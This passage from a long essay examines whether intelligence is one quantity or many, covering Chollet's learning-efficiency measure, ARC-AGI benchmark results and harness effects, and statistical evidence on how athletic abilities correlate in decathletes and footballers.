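Both conclusions are sound as warnings against judging a system on a single result. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel overstate the second when they say that such a score "cannot warrant" any assumption of broader capacities. If language models that score higher on one test also tend to do better on others, a high score on one is some evidence of ability on the rest, and the strength of that evidence depends on the correlation. The first conclusion also has a limit. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence by the range of goals a system can achieve, so failures across much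 of that range do count against it. Even a single odd failure may be reason enough not to use a system for a particular job, whatever it implies about the system's intelligence. For example, a classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may be very capable but still unsuitable for packing fruit.

### Self-improvement without a single scale

Alexander wanted a single quantity mainly to defend talk of an intelligence explosion. The critic he was answering had said that the explosion argument becomes much weaker if "intelligence" is replaced by a list of separate capacities. But the reader who brought up neurons thought the argument is only slightly weaker when intelligence is a vector, a list of numbers with one for each ability.

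A feedback loop in which AI designs better AI still seems possible without a single ranking of abilities. The AI has to be good at what AI research involves, such as programming, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If its successors are better at those things, the process can continue, even if none of them can dribble a football or write a symphony.

The argument can then no longer assume that all abilities improve together. Suppose a research project consists of ten equally long steps that must be done in order. An AI that finishes nine of them instantly but can't help with the tenth makes the project ten times as fast, and getting even better at those nine won't speed it up any further. If intelligence is a vector of abilities, there is also less reason to think that a system that becomes superb at AI research will become superb at, say, persuasion or military planning. How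 much this weakens the argument depends on how many of the necessary abilities lag behind, and nobody can infer that from the idea of a vector.

A lopsided system could still be very powerful. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* includes a toy model with three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each on a scale from 0 to 100. A system's power is the three numbers multiplied together, so a very low score on any of them is costly. Now assume that three systems are equally hard to build:

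| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The most specialised system wins, even though multiplying the scores favours balanced systems. Combining it with a spatial specialist might not help if the two work badly together. In the post's example, the merged system scores 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205. The post suggests that the most dangerous AI might have minimal general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

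All of this depends on the assumption of equal difficulty, which the post offers only as a possibility. The cryptographer Wei Dai objected that people can specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, but evolution has produced no species specialised for either. He took this as a sign that building a general intelligence and letting it specialise is an effective approach. This is some evidence for his view, but natural selection could hardly have favoured skill at chemical engineering before the chemical industry existed. Human designers can aim directly at a narrow goal, as the makers of chess programs did.

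### Whether people are general

The argument so far has treated humans as the standard example of general intelligence, but Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, rejected this in December 2025. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people are highly specialised and that their apparent generality is "simply an illusion". His reason, quoted in Fast Company (2025), is that we are general only "in all of the problems that we can imagine", and there are many we can't imagine. He gave chess as an example of something at which "we suck". People lack the memory and speed to search through enough possible moves.

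Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", which would mean doing well in every possible environment. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but says brains are "extremely general" in a different sense. He wrote that a general system's architecture can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that both the human brain and AI foundation models are "approximate Turing Machines". (A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation.) He also found it "amazing that humans could have invented chess in the first place", given that their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

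In February, Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including LeCun, answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They say that people have neither kind of generality. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

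Both sides use a standard that favours their own conclusion. People can solve only a sliver of all possible problems, but almost all the rest are noise that no learner could predict and nobody would want to. For example, if a question's answer depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, those facts can combine in about a million ways, and a rule assigns a yes or no to each combination. The number of possible rules has more than 315,000 digits. Almost none of these rules has a pattern, so a person or machine could learn one only by memorising about a million answers.

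Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. An old home computer with unlimited memory and time could also carry out any computation, including one that learns, but few people would call it extremely general for that reason. General capability depends on how many useful, unfamiliar tasks a system can learn with the time and memory it actually has. By that test people are general compared with a calculator, as LeCun's critics in Fast Company point out. Carlsen's losses to computers are irrelevant here because they reflect how well people do at one task, not how many they can learn. The invention of chess is more relevant, but it took many people many generations, so it is weaker evidence of what a single brain can do.

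### Specialists that adapt

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to stop aiming at AGI and build specialized systems instead. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. This average gives patternless problems the same weight as any others, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that does well on most of the problems people care about.

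They also argue that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more unrelated tasks has less for each one. They cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that one problem. They think it highly unlikely that an AI asked both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would beat specialists at either. They agree with Sutton that methods based on computing power tend to beat hand-built expertise, but argue that a system that needs no expert knowledge of proteins may still do better if it trains only on proteins.

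They may well be right about who comes first at each task, but a system that comes second at a thousand tasks can still be very useful. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. They also allow for a single system that sends each request to a specialised part of itself. To a user, that system would look much like a generalist.

They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of AGI. Such a system could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and could learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, which avoids testing it on an endless list of things it can already do.

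Measuring how fast a system learns still requires a choice of weights. Suppose one system learns a language in a day and surgery in a year, while another takes a year to learn the language and a day to learn surgery. We can't say which is the faster learner overall without deciding how much each skill matters. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict their definition to tasks with "utility", but they leave open what counts as useful and who decides.

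## The case for measuring how fast a system learns new tasks

Before Goldfeder and colleagues, François Chollet suggested measuring how quickly a system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a machine's skill at a fixed task is almost no evidence of its intelligence, because its makers can produce that skill by building in their own knowledge of the task, as chess programmers did, or by supplying so much training data that the system rarely encounters anything new.

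To show what data alone can do, Chollet, then at Google, describes a lookup table that pairs situations with good responses. Given a new situation, the table returns the response stored for the most similar one. It hardly generalises, but with enough entries it could master any video game. Chollet says beating people this way brings nobody closer to general AI, "whether the task is chess, football, or any e-sport".

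Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, presumably using abilities that would have helped with many other things. A program may play well without such abilities. If an engineer solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution into a program, Chollet thinks the program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it. In his view, no single task can demonstrate a machine's intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of other tasks.

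### Dividing skill by what went into it

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system learns new tasks. For one task, his formula comes down to a ratio:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

- Skill is how well the learner does in the final test.
- Generalisation difficulty is a number from 0 to 1 for how far the test departs from what the learner practised. Chollet takes the shortest program that handles the practice perfectly and asks how much new material would turn it into one that passes the test. If the passing program is 1,000 bits long and 300 of those bits are new, the difficulty is 0.3. Anything the system's makers built in beforehand doesn't count as new.
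- Priors are the share of the passing program that the system's starting knowledge already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives while practising, on the same scale.

The full formula averages this ratio over a chosen set of tasks, weights each task by how much it matters, and lowers the score of learners that reach the required skill only some of the time.

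Generalisation is hard because the simplest rule that fits the practice examples may fail on the test. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The rule "positive numbers are yes" fits both, but it fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "yes". A learner that had kept both examples and given −0.1 the same answer as the nearer one would get it right. Chollet infers that a good learner has to keep information it has no use for yet.

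Now take two footballers who both score 8 out of 10 for shooting, one after 100 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. An FQ test would treat them as equals. Suppose that the test involves unfamiliar angles, with a difficulty of 0.5, and that each player started with know-how worth 100 hours. (Chollet measures information rather than time, but hours are easier to picture.) The ratios are:

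- 100-hour player: (8 × 0.5) / (100 + 100) = 0.02
- 10,000-hour player: (8 × 0.5) / (100 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0004

The first player is about 50 times as efficient. But if she had spent years playing indoor football and started with know-how worth 9,900 hours, her ratio would also fall to 0.0004. If the second player had instead reached 8 in her first 100 hours and kept playing for enjoyment, Chollet wouldn't count the other 9,900 hours, because she learned nothing new in them, and the two players would tie at 0.02. If the coach tests only the exact drill they practised, the difficulty is zero and so are both ratios, however well they shoot. A manager who needs a striker on Saturday would ignore these ratios and compare the players' current skill, which is 8 for both.

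As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, and someone has to choose the tasks and their weights. Chollet accepts that this choice is subjective. He rejects an absolute scale and would use tasks that matter to people, because those are the only ones we can meaningfully assess.

He compares intelligence to physical fitness. He expects a fit person to do well at running, swimming and throwing, but no amount of fitness would help on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. So he thinks learning speed can be compared fairly only between systems that can learn the same tasks to the same standard and start with similar knowledge.

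### Frozen skills

People who think AGI is far off often argue that AI systems have only fixed skills. A typical neural network learns during training, and then its makers stop changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Playing against an opponent who adapts might reveal this limitation, which a fixed test won't.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated 971,000 human games and then, by one estimate, played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. It could win a short match against a professional, but over a hundred games in a month, the professional could find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly while AlphaStar kept playing the same way.

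Chollet says that OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but that less accomplished players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

The argument works against these two programs, but it is less clear that it works against language models. Although their weights are also normally fixed during use, language models can read the rules of a new game, keep notes on what happens and change their play accordingly. Researchers have to test them on unfamiliar tasks to find out how much they can adapt in this way.

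### Many unseen games

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed a test of this kind eight years before Chollet's paper. It started from Legg and Hutter's formula but replaced the set of all environments with games. A computer would draw games at random from a game description language, a code for writing down rules, favouring those with short descriptions that run quickly. Football is excluded because it can't be played on a computer, but football simulations would count.

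For each game, the agent gets a fixed amount of time and divides it between learning and evaluation. Rewards from the learning phase don't count, so the agent can experiment freely. It decides when to switch to evaluation and can't switch back. Schaul and colleagues considered scoring improvement between early and late attempts, but an agent could cheat by playing badly at first. They use the average reward per game because an agent could get a high total by playing very fast and at random.

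Many randomly drawn games would be pointless because they are impossible or trivial. Schaul and colleagues argue that the ranking of agents would still depend on the interesting games, since every agent would fail the impossible ones and every half-decent agent would learn the trivial ones. They concede that if the language used to describe the games can express only board games, the test would cover a narrow range of abilities.

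Unlike Chollet, they don't adjust agents' scores for what the agents know at the start. An agent that needs no practice can skip the learning phase. Drawing unseen games makes it harder to build in the answers, but if the description language is public, a developer can generate as many practice games as the budget allows. Chollet made this objection to later tests that used automatically generated game levels, and it is one reason he wanted people to write most of the tasks in his own test.

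### The ARC tests

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of input and output grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. One puzzle might require completing a symmetrical pattern, and another moving a red shape until it touches a blue one. The puzzles involve no language or schooling. They rely on knowledge that developmental psychologists think people have from birth, such as how to count small numbers, that objects persist, and that some objects pursue goals.

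*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The program that won the first public competition, in 2020, solved only about 20%, by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives the best competition score in 2024 as 53.5%, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives it as 55.5%.

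The larger advance came in late 2024 from OpenAI's o1 and o3, which worked through a problem at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that language models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite the extra training data they had received since 2019. This suggests that the test measured an ability that models couldn't gain from more data alone, at least for a while.

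ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the grids but used rules with more steps. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%.

ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them. They considered the games too similar if that program was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

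Chollet had suggested in 2019 that an interactive test would be closer to his definition, because it could count how much feedback a system needs. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions. The score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25%. The test cuts the AI off at about five times the human count, which would earn 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, clearing only the first level at human speed earns a fifteenth of the marks.

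These are the main results so far. The public games are easier than the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize keeps for testing companies' models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Games | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | No added tools or game strategies | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard harness | 13.3% |
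| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's memory settings | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | OpenAI's memory settings | 99.9% |

The best score at release was 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper. If every game had five levels, a model could get that score by completing only the first level, at human speed, in one of every 13 games.

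ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test if at least two finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but we should expect a figure well below 100% when many people don't finish.

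### What the model can remember

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes each screen to the model, returns the model's move to the game and determines what the model can remember. OpenAI found that the harness ARC Prize was using discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, and it lost access to the oldest moves once the record grew too long.

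OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises older material rather than deleting it. Together they raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The effect on GPT-6 Astra was larger still, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026. With the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's memory features, its best score was 99.9%. It still scored 96.7% with that harness when reasoning was switched off, so memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning on these games.

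TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which news reports widely compared, come from different harnesses. The comparable rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for a few months.

ARC Prize originally said that it would use no harness for official scores, because a well-designed one can contain the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another. Some of the skill behind the higher score seems to have come from the harness's designers. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard and the Provider Adapter harnesses. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

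OpenAI's memory settings contain no strategy for these games, so they are not the same kind of trick as Duke's. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter seems better for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing it with other models.

### Training for the test

A more serious objection is that ARC is itself a narrow family of tasks, and developers can train for it. *ARC-AGI-3* largely concedes this for the first two versions. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. ARC Prize believes this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, in which 3 means green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

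Small specialised systems also do well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the older test. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a score of 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using a program that has no neural network and runs for about 30 seconds per puzzle.

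The third version is also vulnerable to trial and error. In a 2025 preview competition, a small network scored 12.58% on three hidden games by learning which actions would change the screen and using that to guide its trials.

Chollet expected some of this. In 2019 he hoped that a system with human-level scores on ARC could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called the claim "highly speculative". He also listed one weakness of the test as the lack of evidence that its scores predict anything else.

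ARC Prize's main defence against practice is to keep changing the test. In ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less. This makes Astra's result more impressive, because its training carried over to games meant to differ from the public ones. But all the games share a grid, a few controls and a style of design, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how much Astra practised on similar material.

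Each new version's starting score is also hard to interpret. The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so a new version is likely to begin with low scores however capable the systems are at other tasks. This partly explains the 0.50% score in March.

### Faster than people, but not AGI

With OpenAI's memory settings and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had predicted that efficiency would still separate people from AI even after AI could finish the games. It now says that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

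The result counts against the strong form of the frozen-skills argument. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, and in the Standard harness it invented a compact notation to keep track of objects and plans. However, the median human attempt at these games lasted only 7.4 minutes, so success in them is little evidence that a system can learn a job over several months.

The result also doesn't show that Astra is more intelligent than people by Chollet's definition. His ratio divides by priors as well as experience. The number of actions in the game measures only experience, and Astra's priors include everything relevant that it learned in training. The designers tried to make such knowledge useless by keeping the games novel and simple, but it's hard to know how well they succeeded. People also bring years of experience to the games.

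Counting actions also leaves out computing costs. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt. Chollet mentions computing and energy efficiency as alternatives, but his formula does not include them.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove that a system is AGI, and it does not claim that Astra qualifies. The benchmark's games have fixed rules, definite goals and mechanics that involve no chance, whereas real problems are often open-ended. ARC Prize does call Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization".

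That is a reasonable position, but it weakens the test as a measure of general intelligence. If a near-perfect score doesn't settle whether a system is AGI, the test can at most rule AGI out. A low score seemed to do that in March. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so a low score may partly reflect the test conditions.

### When stored skill is enough

Perhaps learning speed matters less than Chollet thinks, because most useful work relies on skills that people already have. Patients want a surgeon who operates well, and few would ask how long the surgeon took to learn. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when people want a system to do only the task specified, but he thinks it is the wrong measure when conditions change or the system has to take on new work.

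*ARC-AGI-3* goes further and argues that AI models can already automate work in any field where they have enough background knowledge and a reliable way to check answers. It predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. If this is right, a system could have enormous practical effects without learning as efficiently as a person.

Prior knowledge makes learning faster, but Chollet's ratio gives a system a lower score for having it. Suppose one system starts with 500 hours' worth of relevant knowledge and needs 10 more hours to learn a new accounting package, while another starts with none and needs 100. If they reach the same skill, the ratio ranks the second about five times as high, because it divides by 100 hours rather than 510, but a firm would choose the first. This isn't a mistake in the formula, since Chollet isn't trying to measure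 usefulness, but general capability depends on stored knowledge as well as efficient learning.

Machines have another advantage that the ratio ignores. A developer can train a program once and copy it a million times, while every footballer has to learn to shoot from scratch. Even 60,000 years of practice may therefore be worth the expense if the task stays the same and the practice is available. Programs can practise StarCraft by playing against themselves indefinitely. But psychotherapy sessions are private and almost no transcripts exist, so a system that needs thousands of times as many examples as a trainee therapist may never get them.

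## Whether athletic ability is one thing

Alexander's case for intelligence relies on an analogy with strength, and Richardson's relies on football. Both make assumptions about athletes that researchers can check, mainly that people who do well on one physical test tend to do well on others. If they don't, sport is a poor model for a single mental ability.

### Batteries of physical tests

In 1972 Baumgartner and Zuidema gave a set of physical tests, including hand grip, pull-ups and a 75-yard dash, to 283 male and 336 female college students in Michigan. Among the men, most pairs of tests correlated positively and none correlated negatively, even though extra upper-body muscle is weight that a runner has to carry. The women's results were similar, with weaker correlations for upper-body strength. Marsh and Redmayne found the same basic pattern in 1994 among 105 students at two private girls'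 schools in Sydney, as did Ibrahim and colleagues in 2011 among 330 Malaysian students aged 12 to 15.

Similar tests also correlated more strongly with each other. People who could do many chin-ups could nearly always do many pull-ups, whereas grip strength only weakly predicted speed in the dash.

Mental tests show the same pattern. In a battery taken by 12,813 members of the American armed forces, arithmetic reasoning correlated strongly with knowledge of mathematics. Paragraph comprehension correlated more weakly, but still positively, with the ability to identify targets. Tests of 365 Scots, 111 adults in Boston and 688 American college students produced similar results.

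The mental correlations were somewhat stronger overall, but the samples differ too much to show that mental abilities are more closely related than physical ones. The Boston adults were aged 18 to 60, and a wide age range can raise correlations. The Michigan participants were all college students, mostly close in age. Their results were also separated by sex, which matters a lot for strength and speed. If grip and sprinting correlate at 0.2 within each sex, and men average 1.5 standard deviations higher on both, the correlation in a mixed group with equal numbers of men and women would be 0.49.

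Other differences should have the opposite effect. The armed forces turn away applicants who do badly on an entrance test, which should weaken the correlations between test scores among those they accept. The Malaysian students were at an age when some have grown much more than others, which should strengthen the correlations between their scores. A fair comparison would require giving both kinds of test to the same people.

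### Trade-offs among decathletes

These were mostly ordinary students, and trade-offs might be easier to see among athletes close to the limits of what a body can do. Sprinting relies on fast muscle fibres that tire quickly, and distance running relies on slower fibres that don't, so nobody can have the ideal legs for both.

In 2002 biologists at the University of Antwerp, including Robbie Wilson, looked for trade-offs between events in the results of 600 world-class decathletes, who each compete in four runs, three jumps and three throws. To their surprise, performances in every pair of events correlated positively. The better sprinters, for example, were on average also the better distance runners.

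But among the 133 athletes who had scored more than 8,000 points, speed over 100 metres and speed over 1,500 metres correlated at −0.21. The biologists suspected that differences in general quality had hidden this trade-off in the full sample.

Sprinting and endurance can be positively correlated across athletes even if there is a trade-off between them. Suppose that a certain mix of muscle fibres adds 0.5 standard deviations to sprinting and takes 0.5 away from endurance. On its own, this would produce a correlation of 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25. Suppose also that good health and training, which are unrelated to the fibres, add 0.7 to both. That contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the observed correlation is −0.25 + 0.49 = 0.24.

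Selecting the best athletes can create a negative correlation where no trade-off exists. Suppose athletes score from 1 to 5 for both sprinting and endurance, and all 25 combinations are equally common, so the correlation is zero. If a competition admits only athletes with a total of at least 8, six combinations remain: 3 and 5, 4 and 4, 5 and 3, 4 and 5, 5 and 4, and 5 and 5. The correlation among these is −0.50, because an athlete who scores 3 for sprinting can get in only with a 5 for endurance. The −0.21 among the top decathletes is therefore poor evidence of a trade-off. The positive correlations among all 600 athletes are impressive, however, because those athletes had also been selected as world-class by their total points.

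The Antwerp team also compared each pair of events after adjusting for the athletes' results in the others. Of the 45 pairs, 13 still had a clearly positive correlation, 2 had a clearly negative one, and 30 had no clear correlation. Both negative pairs involved the 1,500 metres, once with the 100 metres and once with the shot put.

Their other main result was a correlation of −0.37 between an athlete's best event and his average across all ten. *Determinants of success in the Olympic decathlon* (2005), a reply that offers a "complementary view", describes how they used this to support the principle of allocation, an idea from ecology that an animal can excel at one task only at the expense of its average performance at the rest. But both kinds of trade-off appeared only after the team had corrected for general ability, so both results depend heavily on how the correction works.

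### How large the trade-offs are

Two biologists later collected the personal bests of 611 American college decathletes. All 45 correlations between pairs of events were again positive, ranging from 0.20 to 0.84. The weakest were between the 1,500 metres and events other than the 400 metres.

They also tested several ways of correcting for general quality on simulated athletes, for whom they knew the right answer. The Antwerp method of adjusting for the other events gave erratic results. A method that the geneticist Sewall Wright published in 1932 was the most accurate. When they applied it to the college athletes, most of the remaining correlations were smaller than 0.1. The correlation between the 100 metres and the 1,500 metres was −0.07, and the largest trade-offs, between the 400 metres and the throws, were only −0.12 to −0.14.

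To show what −0.07 would mean in practice, they imagined changing an average athlete's body so that he ran the 1,500 metres 42.7 seconds faster, which would put him in the top 2.5%. He would then run the 100 metres 0.064 seconds slower. That would have dropped an athlete about one and a half places in the 100 metres at the 2014 championships, but it is a small loss compared with the improvement in the 1,500 metres.

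Even this estimate is hard to interpret. "General quality" includes the effects of circumstances such as a good coach or a recent illness, which anyone studying how bodies work would want to remove. But it may also include a physical difference they would want to measure, because some people may have bodies that respond well to every kind of training. Correlations alone can't separate this difference from the effects of circumstances.

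Whether "athletic" is a useful description depends little on why the correlations exist. A decathlete who is well ahead of another in most events will probably be ahead in the rest too. The trade-offs are small enough to matter mainly between nearly equal athletes, which is also where Alexander expects a single ranking to fail.

### Skill and athleticism in football

Football requires ball control as well as speed and stamina. Wilson studied these abilities at the University of Queensland, using players from its semi-professional club. He told Medical Xpress (2009) that tests on sixteen tasks had produced "no evidence of any correlations between maximal athletic performance and skill".

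His group also looked for trade-offs between five athletic tasks. Players who did very well at one tended to do better at the others, which is the opposite of what the principle of allocation predicts. After correcting for overall quality, the group found that players who ran 1,500 metres faster did worse at squatting, jumping and agility.

That correction is flawed, as its simplest form shows. Subtracting each player's average from his scores leaves differences that must add up to zero, so a player who is above his own average at one task must be below it at another. With five equally correlated tasks, the corrected scores will correlate at −0.25 even if no trade-off exists. Negative correlations that appear only after such a correction are therefore weak evidence of a trade-off. The two biologists who had studied the college decathletes applied Wright's method to these footballers and found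 a correlation of 0.11 between the 1,500 metres and a 40-metre sprint, but the data were too uncertain to show whether the correlation was positive.

The group's best-known result is about playing well. Wilson, David and colleagues (2017), in *Skill not athleticism predicts individual variation in match performance of soccer players*, used path analysis, a method for estimating how several related traits contribute to an outcome. STACK's *New Study Reveals the Most Important Attribute for Soccer Success* lists the tests:

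- athletic ability: a 1,500-metre run, a 40-metre sprint, a jump, a squat test and an agility course
- skill: dribbling, juggling, passing, volleying and heading
- balance: standing on one foot on a foam platform with eyes closed.

The players then competed in one-on-one football tennis and eleven-a-side matches. In both, players with more skill and better balance tended to do better, but athletic ability made no detectable difference. Skill also predicted how the ball moved between players in the matches.

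The University of Queensland's *Soccer success is all about skill* (2017) says that a player's performance depends on skill "rather than their athletic ability". That claim is too broad, because a semi-professional club has few really slow players, and this range restriction would weaken any correlation between speed and success. In the same announcement, Wilson complains that youth teams reject skilful children aged nine to eleven because they can't run fast enough. If he is right, much of the selection for speed happens before anyone measures an adult team.

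Selection could also explain why the 2009 tests found no link between skill and athleticism. If clubs will take a slow player who is skilful or a clumsy one who is fast, the correlation between skill and speed among their players will weaken or even reverse, as it did between sprinting and endurance in the imaginary competition.

In the follow-up in Brazil, *Predicting the defensive performance of individual players*, Wilson and colleagues had 21 academy players with an average age of 17 take turns attacking and defending in 1,090 one-on-one bouts. A player's success in defence correlated at 0.56 with his dribbling speed and at 0.20 with his sprinting speed, and the second correlation was too weak to rule out chance. With 21 players, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.80 for dribbling and from about −0.25 to 0.58 for sprinting. These ranges overlap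 so much that the study doesn't establish that dribbling matters more than sprinting. However, *Technical skill not athleticism predicts an individual's ability to maintain possession* (Wilson, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reported the same contrast for keeping the ball in small-sided games, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The Brazilian players also dribbled and sprinted along five courses, from a straight line to one with 20 turns. A single component captured 82% of the differences in dribbling speed across the courses and 73% of those in sprinting speed, so dribbling and sprinting each work well as single abilities, at least for these players. The four senior coaches' joint ranking of the players as defenders correlated at 0.59 with their success in defending, but only weakly with dribbling. Together, the ranking and dribbling speed explained more than half of the variance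 in defending, which suggests that the coaches had noticed something useful that dribbling speed didn't measure.

### A decathlon score or a height

In the LessWrong post *IQ and Magnus Carlsen, Leo Messi and the Decathlon*, ragintumbleweed (2017) argued that IQ is more like a decathlon score than like height. A decathlon score combines several abilities that we could also measure separately, whereas height seems to be one thing. ragintumbleweed also argued that outstanding success in a field depends on outstanding talent in some narrower part of intelligence, so IQ can't fully explain or predict such success.

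The professional basketball players Allen Iverson and Yao Ming were both great, but they had different athletic strengths. Iverson was under six feet tall but extraordinarily quick, while Yao was extremely tall and had good coordination. An overall athleticism score would not show this difference.

The essayist Gwern replied that the best person at one thing is usually not the best at another, even when the two correlate strongly. The best basketball player isn't the tallest, but height is real and still affects performance in basketball. Similarly, finding a great scientist or chess player who doesn't have the highest IQ is not evidence about what IQ is.

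If two traits, X and Y, both follow a normal distribution, we can estimate how far apart their extremes should be by counting how many people score higher on Y than the person who scores highest on X. The table gives typical counts.

| Correlation between X and Y | Among 100 people | Among 1 million | Among 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 7 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 360 | 11,000 |
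| 0.5 | 11 | 7,900 | 1.2 million |

The correlation is the same in every column, but the top scorer on X ranks lower on Y as the population grows, because a larger population contains more people who score slightly lower on X but have some separate advantage on Y. At a correlation of 0.7, the best of a million people at X would typically be about 3.4 standard deviations above average at Y, which is still exceptional.

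In his own, more dramatic example, Gwern imagined a correlation of 0.99 between X and Y among a billion people and said that the champion on X could be hundreds of thousands or millions of places down on Y. With bell-shaped distributions, a gap that large would require a correlation of about 0.6 or less. His general point still holds, since correlations between different human abilities are nearly always well below 0.99.

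He also denied that height is as simple as ragintumbleweed supposed. Some families have long legs or long necks, and a researcher could measure each part of the body separately. Most genes that affect height affect the whole body, but some act on particular parts. Measured height also varies with the time of day and the person's shoes.

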